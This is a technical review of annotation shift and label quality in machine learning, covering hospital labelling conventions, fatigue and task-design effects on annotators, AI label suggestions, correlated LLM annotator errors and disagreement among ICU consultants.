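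An invented example isolates the effect of annotation shift. Suppose two hospitals have identical scanners that show the severity of a disease perfectly, and that severity is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among the patients at each. Hospital A calls patients diseased from severity 5 upwards, and hospital B from severity 6. Hospital A then labels 50% of its patients positive, and hospital B labels 40%. They would label a patient differently only if the severity was at least 5 but below 6, which is the case for 10% of patients.

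A model that perfectly copies A's rule flags everyone B calls diseased, so its sensitivity at B is 100%. It also flags the patients between 5 and 6, whom B calls healthy. These patients make up one-sixth of those below B's cut-off, so the model's specificity is 83%. A model that perfectly copies B's rule makes the opposite errors at A. It never flags a patient A calls healthy, so its specificity is 100%, but it misses the patients between 5 and 6. They make up one-fifth of those A calls diseased, so its sensitivity is 80%.

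On these scores, A's model seems to raise false alarms and B's model seems to miss patients, although each follows its own hospital's rule perfectly. The scores do not show which hospital is right. If treatment helps patients with severity 5 or higher, the "false alarms" at B are patients whom B's radiologists should have labelled as diseased.

The AUC does not reflect this disagreement. If a model's score rises with severity, every patient B labels diseased scores higher than every patient B labels healthy, and the same holds for A's labels. The AUC is therefore 1.0 in both directions. Reporting only the AUC would make both models appear to transfer perfectly, even though they would disagree with the local radiologists on one patient in ten.

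### When the scanner differs instead

Castro and colleagues define annotation shift as a change in P(label | image). Machine-learning researchers call a change in this probability "concept shift", and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes it to changes in diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or the definition of the outcome.

*A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (Ianatchkova, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, defines annotation shift differently, as a change in P(label | target state), meaning that patients with the same condition get different labels. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) had already used the same formula for groups of patients within a dataset whose annotators apply a different policy to each group.

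Ianatchkova makes the change because P(label | image) can differ between hospitals whose labelling rules are identical. The paper's example is radiologists who adapt to their scanner. Suppose hospitals A and B both call patients diseased at severity 5 or above, but B's scanner makes every case look one point milder. B's radiologists know this, so they call a case diseased when it looks like a 4 or above. An image that looks like a 4.5 gets a negative label at A and a positive one at B. P(label | image) therefore differs between the hospitals, even though a patient of any given severity gets the same label at both.

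A model from A would still fail at B. It flags cases that look like a 5 or more, which at B means a true severity of at least 6, so its sensitivity falls to 80%. Someone who saw only the images and labels would conclude that B's radiologists apply a looser standard. If B's radiologists then relabelled their images by A's rule of thumb, they would start to miss patients between 5 and 6. The remedy is to correct the images. Butler and colleagues describe a similar fictional case in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Reweighting the data doesn't help, because the two hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same patient.

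Ianatchkova's definition has a weakness of its own, which appears if B's radiologists do not adapt. They then call a case diseased when it looks like a 5, as A's radiologists do, and miss the patients between 5 and 6. P(label | target state) has changed although nobody changed a labelling rule, because annotators see the condition only through the image. A's model agrees with every one of B's labels and misses the same patients. The three versions of the example compare as follows:

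| What differs at hospital B | P(label given image) | P(label given severity) | A's model, scored on B's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is 6 instead of 5 | Changes | Changes | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 83% |
| Disease looks milder and radiologists adapt | Changes | Stays the same | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 100% |
| Disease looks milder and radiologists do not adapt | Stays the same | Changes | Sensitivity and specificity 100% |

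So neither probability alone isolates the labelling rule. The new definition is still more useful to a doctor, because it concerns whether patients with the same disease get the same label. But checking it directly requires an independent measure of the disease.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) argue in *No Fair Lunch* that different causes can produce identical images and labels. In one of their examples, a program extracts labels from chest X-ray reports from two regions that use different languages, and it works better in one language. An image model could then learn to recognise each region's scanners and reproduce the poorer labels for one region's patients. From the images and labels alone, this might look like a real difference in disease between the regions. Researchers who suspect such a difference in labelling have no trustworthy reference standard to test against, and may have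 to relabel the data under a single policy.

### Three tests for annotation shift

Ianatchkova does not try to prove annotation shift, but combines three tests to judge whether it is a plausible explanation.

One check is to train a classifier to tell which site an input came from. If its accuracy on new cases is close to 50%, it has found no difference between the sites' inputs, so a difference in scanners is a less likely explanation. Another check is to compare how often each label occurs at the two sites. A difference in frequency may come from the patients or from the labelling rule. Equal frequencies don't rule out either, because differences in patients and labelling can cancel out.

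The third test is to train one model at each site, test both models at both sites, and look at the direction of their errors. Ianatchkova summarises it as

net direction = P(prediction > label) − P(prediction < label)

With yes-or-no labels, the net direction equals the share of cases that the model flags minus the share that the annotators labelled positive. In the example with two cut-offs, A's model flags 50% of B's patients and B's radiologists call 40% diseased, so the net direction is +0.10. For B's model at A, it is −0.10. This reversal is the main sign of annotation shift. If a model is simply worse at a new site, its errors could lean in either direction, but there is no particular reason to expect that direction to reverse when the sites are swapped.

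The scanner example with adapting radiologists also produces a reversal, of −0.10 and +0.10, so the third test depends on the first to rule out a difference in the images. The first test is weak in that example because the apparent severities overlap heavily, running from 0 to 10 at A and from −1 to 9 at B. Even the best possible site classifier would be right only 55% of the time, and with a few hundred images a researcher could easily mistake that accuracy for chance.

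### Results on simulated patients

Ianatchkova first tried the tests on simulated data, where the cause of each shift is known. Each patient had a severity drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model received two features, a noisy measure of severity and an irrelevant number. At site A, the label was positive if the severity was at least 0. In each simulation, site B differed from site A in only one respect. Each site had 5,000 patients, and all the classifiers were simple linear models.

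With ideal classifiers, this set-up implies the following values:

| What differs at site B | Accuracy of site classifier | Positive labels at B | Net direction, A's model at B | Net direction, B's model at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Labels are positive from −0.7 instead of 0 | 50% | 76% | −0.26 | +0.28 |
| Average severity is 0.7 instead of 0 | 62% | 76% | −0.02 | +0.06 |
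| The irrelevant number is higher by 2 | 84% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Disease looks milder by 1 | 67% | 50% | −0.31 | +0.31 |

The looser labelling rule and the more severe disease produce the same share of positive labels, so label frequencies cannot separate them. The direction of the errors can, because the reversal is large under the looser rule and very small when only the patients differ. Ianatchkova's simulations also showed a strong reversal for the first and weak effects for the second. (The thesis describes A's model as over-predicting at B under the looser rule. It must under-predict there, as it does in the later experiment on X-rays, but the models still err in opposite directions.)

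A scanner that makes disease look milder produces an even larger reversal than the looser rule does. Only the site classifier and the unchanged label frequencies indicate that the scanner is the cause, and those frequencies could also change if the patients changed at the same time. Ianatchkova therefore classes this shift as not reliably distinguishable from annotation shift without outside evidence. By contrast, the site classifier easily detects the irrelevant number, which does not harm the predictions.

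An irrelevant feature becomes harmful if it carries information about the label. When Ianatchkova built the label into the irrelevant number at site B, the models transferred much worse, and removing the number restored their accuracy. Butler and colleagues note that dermatologists often draw marks around suspicious moles and that marking habits vary between clinics. A model trained on skin photographs can learn to rely on these marks and then fail at a clinic that uses them differently. The marks may be harder to remove than a known feature in a simulation, because they can lie next to the mole or on top of it.

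Ianatchkova also varied the size of the shifts. As B's cut-off moved further from A's, the net direction ranged from about −0.35 to 0.50, and the reversal usually remained visible even when the patients also differed. When the two cut-offs were close together, a difference in the patients could hide or imitate the reversal, so a slight difference in labelling habits between two hospitals could easily go undetected.

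### Results on osteoarthritis X-rays

The second experiment used hip X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large collection of images from people with or at risk of the disease. Radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and they often disagree about the lower grades. Ianatchkova trained image classifiers on 4,708 hips and tested them on 1,008 others. At site A, grades 2 and above counted as positive, so about 7% of the labels were positive. Ianatchkova simulated site B from the same X-rays by altering the labels, the selection of patients or the image quality.

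Grade 1 also counted as positive at B, to imitate annotation shift. The site classifier was right 51% of the time, as expected, because the images were identical. The net direction was −0.02 for A's model at B and +0.18 for B's model at A.

The apparent reversal in these figures has to be judged against A's model on A's own labels, where the net direction was already +0.12 because the model flagged about 19% of hips and only 7% had a positive label. Measured from that baseline, A's model was 0.14 lower at B and B's model was 0.06 higher at A. The fall of 0.14 adds nothing to the comparison of label frequencies. A's model flags the same hips whichever rule supplies the labels, so the fall is just the extra 14% of hips that become positive when grade 1 counts. The new evidence is the difference of 0.06, or about 60 more flagged hips out of 1,008. It is in the expected direction but small, given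 that the change in labelling rule tripled the share of positive labels.

To simulate prevalence shift, Ianatchkova removed 80% of the grade 0 hips from B. This produced nearly the same label frequencies as the new labelling rule, and the net directions were small and similar for both models. The site classifier reached only 53%, even though most of the healthy hips were missing from B. A result near 50% is therefore weak evidence that two hospitals have similar patients.

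When Ianatchkova combined the two changes, the net direction was −0.24 for A's model at B and +0.09 for B's model at A. Both models moved downwards, because even +0.09 is below the baseline of +0.12. Ianatchkova interprets the opposite signs as a trace of annotation shift, but the difference in sign disappears when the values are measured against the baseline.

For the last condition, Ianatchkova blurred B's images and reduced their contrast, as an older scanner might. The site classifier identified every image correctly, the AUC barely changed, and both net directions stayed positive. The tests correctly attributed the difference to the scanner, but this was an easy case because blurring did not make the disease look consistently milder or more severe. Scanner differences that do have that effect imitate annotation shift in the simulation.

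The method also works only when labelling rules differ in one direction, such as when one site uses a stricter cut-off. If B's annotators are simply less careful, or confuse two particular diseases, the errors may have no overall direction. Ianatchkova acknowledges this and adds that real hospitals may differ in scanners, patients and grading at once. The thesis does not include a trial of the tests on two real hospitals. The tests are best used to decide where to look further, for example by comparing the labels with an expert consensus, an independent measurement or the later course of the disease.

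### Why the labelling convention has to be documented

Running all three tests requires labels from both sites, and a hospital that has just bought a model may have none. Some methods do not need them. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that distinguishes between a change in prevalence, a change in the images, and a mixture of both, on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Its categories do not include annotation shift. If only the labelling rule differs, the new site's images are the same as before, so the change cannot be detected from them.

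A large difference in labelling can go unnoticed even when researchers know what to look for. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort breast tumours into types by gene activity. The training collection used six types, but a second collection of 987 tumours used a standard with only five, which omitted the type called "claudin-low". The model labelled 75 of the 987 tumours claudin-low, and every one counted as an error.

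The model's accuracy was 73.8% both on new cases from the first collection and on the second collection, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed a problem. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model to the five permitted types, its accuracy on the second collection rose to 79.7% without retraining. The entire improvement came from matching the model's answers to the local convention.

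Liu and colleagues tested whether a program could discover the missing type from the model's unlabelled predictions. A standard method for estimating the frequency of each type gave claudin-low a 7.5% share of the labels, when its true share was zero. The predictions looked the same as they would if the type were rare. A second method, designed to detect missing types, did worse in simulations and sometimes reported one when none was missing. Liu and colleagues note that these failures do not prove that every method would fail. But one line of documentation listing the five types would have answered the question, and they conclude that researchers should take the permitted labels from the documentation.

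## Experiments on labelling conditions: task design, order, fatigue and suggested answers

The design of the labelling screen, how long annotators have been working and whether a program suggests answers can all change the labels, but a list of permitted labels does not record these conditions. If the changes consistently go in the same direction, the model learns them; otherwise, they mostly average out.

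### Five screen designs for the same tweets

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the layout of a labelling task affects the labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received three sets of labels under every design.

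| Screen design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

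Annotators gave the fewest positive labels of both kinds when the two categories appeared on a single screen. They may have ticked the first suitable box and moved on, or seeing the categories side by side may have led them to distinguish the two more sharply. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The effects may also be larger than on an ordinary sample, because the 3,000 tweets came from an older dataset whose annotators had disagreed about 1,925 of them.

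In Designs D and E, each question got fewer positive answers when annotators answered it on their second pass through the tweets than when it was asked on the first pass. For hate speech, 31.8% of second-pass answers were positive, against 33.5% on the first pass. For offensive language, the figures were 54.4% and 59.0%. Kern and colleagues suggest that boredom and fatigue lowered the quality of the second pass, but say they have not tested this.

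They then trained a separate set of models on each design's labels, using versions of BERT, a language model that can be adapted to classify text. They trained each model on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750 against labels from all five designs. The models did not each score best on labels from their own design, which would be expected if they had learned that design's labelling habits. Against the combined labels, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) ranged only from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech and from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language.

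This result does not show that the designs are interchangeable, partly because the scores detect this kind of difference poorly. A model that has learned a stricter rule loses sensitivity on labels from a looser design but gains specificity, so its balanced accuracy may hardly change. The AUC, which Kern and colleagues also report, does not depend on the cut-off. They also scored the models against individual people's labels instead of a majority vote, and disagreement between individuals can easily hide a difference of a few percentage points. Some designs also produced labels that were harder for every model to predict. Models for offensive language scored worse on labels from design D than on those from design E, whichever design they were trained on.

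The models' predictions differed less between designs than the annotators' labels did. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each pair of designs using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. For hate speech, alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for the labels and from 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. This would be expected if much of the disagreement between labels was random error by individual annotators. It is unclear how much came from the designs, because Kern and colleagues do not report how well two separate groups of annotators agree when they use the same design.

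A screen design therefore introduces a small systematic error, because it shifts the share of positive labels in the same direction for everyone who uses it. Kern and colleagues recommend mixing several designs in one dataset, which would at least keep a model from learning the effect of a single design.

### Position in the batch

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same labels to see whether annotators' answers changed as they worked. Annotators labelled fewer tweets hateful or offensive as they moved through the batch of 50. The researchers estimated that the 50th tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

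These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers shuffled each batch once and showed it in the same order to all 15 annotators, so each tweet appeared at only one position. A similar trend would arise if milder tweets happened to fall near the end of more batches. The published margins of error are also too narrow, because they treat all 44,550 labels as independent when about 15 of them belong to each tweet. If annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.3, the margins should be about 2.3 times as wide. The trend for offensive language would still be statistically significant, but the trend for hate speech would not.

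The decline was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of design and question, and the pattern does not fit any one explanation well. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue or boredom as the cause but say they cannot test this with their data.

If such a decline is real, its effect on a model depends on how developers order the cases. If each annotator gets a new random order, every tweet loses about the same share of its positive labels, which shifts the model's decision boundary and leaves its ranking of the tweets unchanged. But the order is often not random. In active learning, for example, a model selects the cases people label next, often those whose predicted labels are least certain. Tired annotators could then be labelling one recognisable kind of case, and the model could learn to underestimate how often those cases are positive.

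### The same annotator weeks later

Chew and colleagues could only approximate the noise that varies from one occasion to the next, but Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) measured it directly in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They asked people who spoke German and English to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, and then to do so again two to eight weeks later. They report results for the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed all the attention checks.

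These annotators repeated their own label 74.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.49. If each person has a settled view of each text and departs from it at random, this rate implies an error rate of 15% per label, because two labels match with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Individual rates of consistency ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Someone who guessed would match about half the time, so the person at 20.0% may have confused the two answer options, whose order the researchers had varied.

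The group's majority label was more stable than individual annotators' labels, staying the same for 88.4% of texts (kappa 0.77). Averaging therefore removes a good part of this error, as the theory predicts, but not all of it, because pairs of annotators agreed on only 64.2% of texts. Where opinion is almost evenly split, a few changes of mind can reverse the majority. Half the texts switched language between the rounds, which did not make annotators less consistent.

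Agreement can also decline when a small team labels for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa corrects for the agreement people would reach by guessing evenly among the possible answers. Kappa over the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on the usual scale, so the single figure that most datasets report would have hidden the decline.

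Abdulmumin and colleagues see signs of "autopilot", in which annotators repeat a label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, most consistently for two of the three students. The increase is modest, and a random sequence with the dataset's final mix of labels would have an average run of about 1.6. Runs would also lengthen if one label became more common in the later batches. Working speed did not explain the decline in agreement, since the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable.

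The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for the 2,148 that they labelled over more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that the university calendar explains the difference, because the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines and the students spread their work over more days. But to label 901 tweets within a minute of each other, the students must have been working in step, and they may have talked. If they did, the early agreement overstates the quality of the labels, and the later disagreement better reflects how hard the task was.

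Most of the disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral" (1,448 pairs of labels, against 420 for "positive" and "neutral"). If the students mistook each label for the other, the errors would largely average out. If tired students defaulted to "neutral", a model would learn to miss negative tweets. Counts of disagreements cannot distinguish between these two cases, because they do not show which student was right.

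### Tired readers of medical images

Studies of radiologists provide more direct evidence on fatigue, because hospitals record when each image was read and often learn later whether the patient was ill. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. For each woman, two readers from a group of 360 experts had independently examined the images and decided whether to recall her for further tests.

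The readers recalled fewer women the longer they worked without a break of at least 20 minutes. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% at the 100th woman and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Sensitivity did not measurably change, even counting cancers found within three years of screening, so the fall in recalls was mostly a fall in false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this to a change in the readers' threshold for recall, with no loss in their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue.

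Unlike the tweet data, the study's data could also show whether recall fell because the women at the end of a session looked healthier. In one half of the original trial, the two readers went through the same batch in opposite orders. Recall fell over the session for both readers, so the order of the women cannot be the cause.

A stricter threshold can reduce cancer detection as well as false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues compare their result with a study of 610,104 women in Norway, where false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and cancer detections fell by 5%.

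If developers used recall decisions as labels, the same mammogram could be labelled positive early in a session and negative two hours later. The image does not show when it was read, so a model would learn an average of the readers' thresholds. That average would be higher at a screening centre with long sessions than at one with short sessions, creating an annotation shift between the centres that nobody had chosen or recorded. Labels based on confirmed cancer would largely avoid the problem in the English data, because cancer detection stayed the same as sessions went on.

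In other settings the threshold moves the other way. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) reports a study of almost 100,000 screening examinations in Rhode Island. The odds of recall rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day when radiologists with up to five years' experience read tomosynthesis, which produces hundreds of image slices per woman. At that rate, recall would rise from 9% to about 13% in four hours. There was no such rise among more experienced radiologists, or in either group on ordinary mammograms. The English study measured position in a session and the Rhode Island study measured time of day, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but developers cannot assume that tiredness always makes readers miss things.

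Research on long shifts mostly counts discrepancies, where a later reader disagrees with the first report. According to the review *Fatigue in radiology*, one study of trainees on shifts of more than ten hours found major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones. Another study, of 2.9 million examinations, linked longer shifts and heavier workloads to more major discrepancies. A second review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, cites research in which errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift. It also cites major discrepancy rates for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rates were nearly equal, at 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight.

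Not every hospital shows this pattern. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department where senior staff corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day, though the difference was not significant. Night staff wrote 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Discrepancy rates also do not show the direction of the errors. A tired reader's two discrepancies could be two missed fractures, which would add systematic error, or one missed fracture and one imagined, which would add random error.

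### From tired annotators to trained models

Studies that measure fatigue in real annotators and then follow its effect through to a trained model are hard to find. Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) came close in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, where they trained simple models on the labels that 44 students had given early and late in a session, using tweets about a 2016 US presidential debate. But they were studying practice, and to avoid the effects of fatigue they ignored any labels that students added after the two phases being compared. They also cite earlier findings that labels become more reliable as people get used to a task, so improvement from practice may at first hide a decline from fatigue.

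Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, connected fatigue to trained models, but only in a simulation that assumed annotators performed 2% or 4% worse when tired. Assigning cases to annotators according to their past accuracy, mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors considerably and improved the models slightly. The direction of the errors matters as much as the size of the fatigue effect, and the mammography studies suggest that the direction varies with the task and the reader.

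### When a program suggests the answer

Developers often save time by having a program propose a label, which a person then accepts or corrects. Several people who see the same wrong suggestion may all accept it and so make the same error.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how often people notice wrong suggestions. They showed 2,784 participants tables from company reports, gave them a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the task's rules about which figures count.

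This difference determines whether a majority vote helps. If three people each have a 77% chance of catching an error, independently, the majority will catch it 87% of the time. If each has a 31% chance, the majority will catch it only 23% of the time, which is worse than one person alone. Voting therefore reduces visual slips, which behave like random errors, but not misunderstandings of the rules, which behave like systematic errors.

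The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it does not show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. Some participants might have misapplied the rules on their own. In one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of the same rules, and 79% of participants rejected it, which points more to confusion than to deference.

There was also some evidence that participants deferred to the suggestions. Those who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor showing three wrong suggestions at the start made a clear difference.

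Good suggestions can improve labels. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) divided 21 students into three groups to label tweets about pandemic measures. On tweets that experts had also labelled, the group without suggestions was right 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. A group that saw suggestions from a fixed model was right 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. The third group saw suggestions from a model that kept learning from each student's own answers, and was right 83% of the time.

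These test tweets make the method look better than it is. The model that made the suggestions was trained on the same set of expert-labelled tweets, so in the second group its suggestions were right for 97% of the test tweets. On tweets held back from its training, it was right only 68% of the time. Students in the second group still rejected more than a quarter of the suggestions they saw.

This study also trained models on each group's labels. Models trained on labels from the two groups that received suggestions matched the experts' labels better than models trained on labels from students who worked alone. But the suggestions reflected the experts' answers, and the students' labels passed those answers on to the new models. Although the suggestions here were mostly good, a suggestion model that had learned one hospital's labelling convention could pass that on in the same way.

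### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers also use language models as annotators, and may combine several in the hope that their errors will cancel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of answers from 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A check for disagreement between two models would therefore flag 40% of the questions that both get wrong, instead of the 67% expected from random picks.

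Models from the same company made more of the same errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing weak annotator models with strong ones therefore leaves fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be errors that voting cannot remove.

The comparison with 33% probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and independent annotators would also tend to choose those. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same mistake. A developer who relies on voting still has a problem, because a tempting wrong answer misleads the whole group whatever the reason.

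Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the reference standard for scoring others. In each case, models less accurate than the reference model scored too high, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the reference model had made the same mistake. More accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the reference model had got wrong.

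Adding reviewers does not solve the problem if they all share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, give the example of judges who tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and a quality-control program assumes that each reviewer approves 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. After three approvals, the program will calculate a 64 in 65 (98.5%) chance that the label is right. But if the label favours the longer answer, and the reviewers approve such labels 80% of the time whether they are right or wrong, the approvals carry no information and the chance is still 50%.

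Yang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can become almost certain of a wrong label. Their alternative tracks two possibilities, that the label is right and that a shared bias is supporting it. When further reviews can't distinguish between the two, it can request a new label or refer the case for a final decision. In their experiments, planning several steps ahead in this way cut the combined penalty for errors and checks by about 10% compared with planning one step ahead. The method needs as input which biases to expect and how strongly each affects the reviewers.

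## Experiments in which several experts label the same cases

When several experts label the same patients under the same instructions, differences between the models trained on each expert's labels come from the experts, apart from some random variation in training. Such experiments show whether a model learns the labelling habits of the person who labelled its data, and whether combining the experts' labels removes those habits.

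### Eleven consultants and 60 patient records

Sylolypavan and colleagues used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had all graded the same 60 patient records, drawn at random from about 80,000. Each record held six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline (drugs that support blood pressure), the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathed, the oxygen level in the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. Grades ran from A, for a patient with stable circulation, to E, for a very unstable patient. Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

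The researchers trained a random forest on each consultant's grades and ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records were from within the hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half were from within the hour before a patient died. Cohen's kappa between pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. Fleiss' kappa was 0.236 for the models, compared with 0.383 for the consultants. Three other learning methods gave similar results.

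Two of the consultants show most clearly what the models had learned. Consultants 2 and 8 were both easy to imitate, since their models reproduced more than 70% of their grades on records held back from training. But they used the scale very differently:

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade C in the consultant's own labels | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Grade C in the model's output for Bern | 1.4% | 12.5% |
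| Grade E in the consultant's own labels | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Grade E in the model's output for Bern | 11.2% | 1.5% |

The models gave grade E in Bern about as often as their consultants had in Glasgow, and agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.27. Both consultants seem to have followed a consistent rule, so the disagreement between their models looks more like a difference in convention than the result of carelessness. The numbers are tiny, however. Consultant 8 gave an E to one of 60 patients, so that model had a single example of the grade to learn from.

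### Did the models disagree more than the consultants?

The fall in kappa from 0.383 to 0.236 might mean that training amplifies disagreement. It could also come from the small training set, because changing a few of the 60 labels can alter the whole rule a model learns. The mix of patients also affects kappa, and the Bern records included only patients who were about to leave or die.

One way to separate these explanations would be to have each consultant grade the 60 records twice and train a model on each set of grades. If a consultant's two models also disagreed, lapses and unstable training would explain part of the fall. This experiment had no repeated grades, but Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to study how consistent each consultant is.

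They also found that the models agreed less on patients who were discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on patients who died (0.267), and suggest that experts agree more when predicting death than when deciding on discharge. However, the consultants had graded only how ill each patient was. The researchers later counted an A as a prediction of discharge within the hour and an E as a prediction of death, but a patient can be stable for many hours before leaving, and many patients who arrive at grade E recover.

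The pattern appeared again in a second experiment, which used five hourly records for each of 1,064 Bern patients. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was higher for patients who died, at 0.326 against 0.211 with one set of cut-offs and 0.579 against 0.294 with another. However, this is weak evidence of how doctors decide whom to discharge.

### A vote restricted to consistent experts

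Sylolypavan and colleagues next compared two ways of combining the consultants' grades. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right on 25.4% of the Bern records, compared with 43.8% for a model trained on the majority vote of the three most consistent (numbers 2, 4 and 8). The second model did better than almost every model trained on one consultant. They used cross-validation to measure consistency as the share of a consultant's grades that a model could reproduce on held-back records. They call this "learnability" and recommend checking it before any vote.

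Both scores are poor. Half the Bern patients were discharged, so a program that answered A every time would have scored 50%. Any answer of B, C or D counted as wrong, although a cautious doctor might well choose one. The score therefore depends heavily on how often a model uses the two extreme grades, and using them more often can raise it even if the model judges patients no better.

The second experiment suggests that this explains much of the gap. The researchers averaged each patient's five hourly grades, giving more weight to the later ones, and tried two sets of cut-offs. Under the strict set, a patient counted as discharged only if the model had given an A in all five hours. The restricted vote was clearly better under these cut-offs. Under the looser set, an average from A to C counted as discharge and D or worse as death. All the models did better under the looser set, and the restricted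 vote was only slightly ahead.

Learnability also does not explain why the full vote did badly. Under cross-validation, a model reproduced 71.7% of the full vote's labels and 70.0% of the restricted vote's, so the full vote would have passed the test used to exclude individual consultants. The margin between included and excluded consultants was also small. The model for consultant 4, who was included, reproduced 42 of 60 grades, and the model for consultant 10, who was excluded, reproduced 39.

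If more consistent consultants produced better models, the two scores should rise together across the 11 consultants. The correlation was 0.51 in the first experiment, but with so few consultants the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.85. In the second experiment, it was 0.64 under the strict cut-offs and −0.51 under the looser ones, where more consistent consultants tended to have worse models.

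An expert's labels can also be consistent because the expert follows a simple rule, even if the rule is wrong. A model could perfectly learn the grades of a consultant who graded every patient B, but 60 examples would be too few for it to learn how another consultant weighed all six numbers against each other, even though that consultant might be right more often. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that high learnability may reflect "a simpler decision-making process". Something similar may have happened in *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, where three people judged patients' photographs. A graduate student who kept to the written criteria was closest to the consensus, while the experienced clinicians may have relied more on overall impressions. The student was in the minority in only 5.4% of the cases settled by majority,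 but the student's own vote had helped to form the consensus.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also conclude that there may be no "super expert" whose labels should overrule the others. They could not test this directly because the anonymous data did not show who was senior. They relied instead on the correlation between consistency and performance in Bern, which measures neither experience nor skill. They say that testing the restricted vote requires a larger study with more consultants and more balanced grades.

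### Habits become clearer in the model

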